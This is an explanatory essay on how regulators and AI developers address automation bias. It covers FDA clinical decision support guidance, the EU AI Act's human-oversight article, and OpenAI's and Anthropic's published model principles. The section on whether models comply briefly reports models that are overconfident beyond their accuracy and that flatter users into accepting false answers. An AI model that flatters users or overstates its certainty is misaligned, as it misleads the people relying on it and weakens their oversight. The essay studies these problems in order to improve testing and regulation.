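In its guidance, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias gets worse in urgent situations, because the doctor has too little time to consider other information.

For this reason, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. For example, a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. The AI Clinician would most likely be one too, since it suggests doses for patients whose blood pressure may be falling dangerously.

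The 2026 revision removed urgency from the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency still counts under the fourth. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so programs for urgent decisions still don't qualify.

This line is sensible, but it covers only one reason why doctors don't check. The guidance defines urgency by the patient's condition, while doctors often lack time because of their workload. A surgeon writing a routine painkiller prescription between operations has little time to think, even though the prescription could wait an hour. Lack of time isn't the whole problem either, because the AI's doses influenced those chosen by the doctors in the simulated ward, who were under no time pressure.

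None of the FDA's examples concerns a pre-filled dose. The agency treats evidence-based order sets (groups of standard orders that a doctor can choose from) as exempt if they meet the other criteria. A default number of tablets in such a set would probably be exempt too, even though the evidence that suggestions affect prescriptions is strongest for default numbers.

### Software that offers a single recommendation

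Under the third criterion, software should give doctors options. A program that produces one specific diagnosis or treatment doesn't meet it, because the FDA regards such a program as directing the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it.

In 2026 the FDA relaxed this in practice. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the criteria in every other way, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy. Its examples show where the discretion stops:

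| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts the future risk of events such as heart attacks | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
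| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The change is easy to defend. A developer who has to show several options when only one is appropriate will add options nobody should choose, and this won't make a doctor think harder. Also, a doctor who always takes the first item on a ranked list relies on the software as much as one who sees a single item.

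The difficulty is that the developer is the first to decide that only one option is appropriate, because the FDA doesn't review the software before it goes on sale. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic that the patient is allergic to, and the allergy is missing from her record. A single drug name probably won't remind the doctor to ask about allergies, though a list with a second drug might.

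In several of these examples, a professional should review, revise and finalise the output, not just have the chance to check it. But the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that anyone does this.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA may eventually ask for more from software built on models like those behind chatbots. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, but stresses on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

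The FDA's discussion paper assesses risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026): how far the software directs the user or acts by itself, and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The reasoning is similar to that of the checking rule, in which a larger loss justifies a more laborious check.

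*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists ten areas in which developers might test generative AI medical devices. Two concern calibrated trust. One covers calibration and whether the software defers to clinicians when it should, and it counts false confidence as a safety failure. The other covers communication, including automation bias. The FDA also suggests that software for patients might count as riskier because patients can't check its output, and that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive.

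These would be tests of the software before anyone uses it on patients. They could show that it overstates its certainty, but not how often doctors accept its mistakes. The paper also describes five kinds of clinical evidence. One is shadow deployment, the method in the first plan for the AI Clinician. It measures accuracy but can't measure doctors' reliance on the software, because they never see the output. A prospective study could measure both, but the FDA says it might not require one in every case.

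The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which would save its clients money. Closer monitoring could also produce better evidence about reliance if it covered users. The paper's options include having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs. If the hospital also recorded doctors' final orders, the reviewers could count how many wrong suggestions the doctors had changed. The reviewers would need to judge each suggestion before seeing the doctor's order, because the order might influence their judgment.

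Any of this may take years. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias. The article covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices.

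The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system to carry out. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

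None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of them would have begun. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
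|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date, so a European hospital's dosing software might not have to meet Article 14 until August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The students in Skitka's study still followed many false instructions after learning about the bias. A provider could describe the bias in its instructions for use, and the organisation could add a training session, without either finding out whether users reject wrong suggestions more often.

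The word "effectively" could prove more demanding. Oversight that misses most errors is hardly effective, so a regulator might reasonably ask for evidence that people catch them. But the article doesn't define effective oversight by how many errors people catch, and providers will probably use technical standards to decide what is enough.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rest of the article requires only that people be able to check. Even the two-person rule doesn't require evidence that the checks work. If each person misses 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both will miss about 9%. If both defer to the same score on the screen, they could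 both miss as many as 30%, despite the two approvals on record.

### What developers tell their models

The FDA and the EU regulate the products around a model. Developers can also try to shape how the model itself talks to users, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed descriptions of what they want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as more concerned with character.

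OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the Spec means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. An earlier edition of the Spec, from February 2025, was more specific and ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favours discrimination, because a model does better by hedging only its wrong answers than by hedging every answer or none.

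Both companies have also told their models not to flatter users. The 2025 Spec said the assistant's purpose was to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. Anthropic's constitution adds that Claude shouldn't try to maximise how much people use it or rely on it.

Anthropic asks for more, because it wants explanations to be faithful. Claude's reasoning before an answer may be exploratory, but it should reflect the true reasons for what Claude does and lead into the final answer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants a model to make its actions legible to the people overseeing it. That is useful, but it could mean only a clear record of what the model did. An instruction can't give a model access to its own reasons, and in the prediction experiments, models' own explanations had only a small advantage over borrowed ones.

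Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would "endorse [it] on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine. The constitution also compares an AI with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people trust without verifying every claim. Such trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and people's trust depends on that reliability, which is close to the definition of calibrated trust.

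OpenAI's version puts more weight on the user's choice. A model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had more time to think, and raise these points where appropriate. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they may regret it but should leave the decision to them.

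Users' own reflection is a good standard for choices that depend on what they value. It works less well for errors, because users can endorse relying on an assistant whose mistakes they never noticed. A fairer test would show people which of the answers they accepted were wrong, then ask whether they would want to rely on the assistant in the same way again. Neither company's document requires this.

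### Whether models comply

OpenAI has tested its models against its Model Spec. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes tests from early 2025 that used prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts, along with a pilot study of more than 1,000 users. Early results showed improvement, but more work remained. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the October 2026 edition.

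Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about hard cases. A test based on such examples would also show little about how a model handles hard cases, since any model will express uncertainty about an unknowable question. Users need it to express uncertainty when its answer is plausible but wrong.

Independent experiments have had mixed results, though they mostly tested models older than the current documents. In the audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was much more confident than its accuracy justified, so it fell well short of being truthful about uncertainty. When Jones and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 did, but it still persuaded many of them to accept false answers.

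That last result matters most for calibrated trust. A compliance test examines what the model writes, but a model could follow its developer's instructions well while its users kept accepting its mistakes. Researchers have to test the users as well to find out whether this happens.

### The case for rules about opportunity

Regulators have good reasons to ask that software give doctors the opportunity to check its suggestions. An inspector can read a label to see whether it lists the inputs, but can't watch every doctor who signs an order. A developer controls what its software displays, but not how many patients a hospital gives each doctor. It would be unfair to ban a program because the doctors on one understaffed ward never read its output.

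Rules that give users the opportunity to check suggestions also leave room for professional judgement. A doctor who knows that a program is nearly always right about a harmless drug can reasonably skip that check and spend the time checking advice about a dangerous one. A law that made her check everything would waste much of that time and would probably lead her to click through the checks. Requiring a minimum number of rejections would be worse, since she could comply by rejecting good advice.

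These objections are strong against policing individual doctors, but much weaker against testing the software with a sample of them. The developer could give doctors realistic cases, plant errors in some of the suggestions and publish how many the doctors caught. It would also have to publish how many correct suggestions they rejected, because a doctor who rejects every suggestion catches every error.

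Such a test needn't be large. If doctors catch about 80% of the errors, testing 62 doctors on one wrong suggestion each is enough to measure that rate to within about ten percentage points. The simulated ward study included 38 doctors, and a test on a computer would be simpler to run.

The hospital would have to repeat the test after some months, with its own staff and usual workload, because people check less as they get used to a system. Regulators might begin by requiring developers to publish the figures, without setting a pass mark. A hospital choosing between two programs could then see, for example, that doctors caught 80% of the errors with one and 30% with the other, even if both developers had disclosed everything the FDA recommends.
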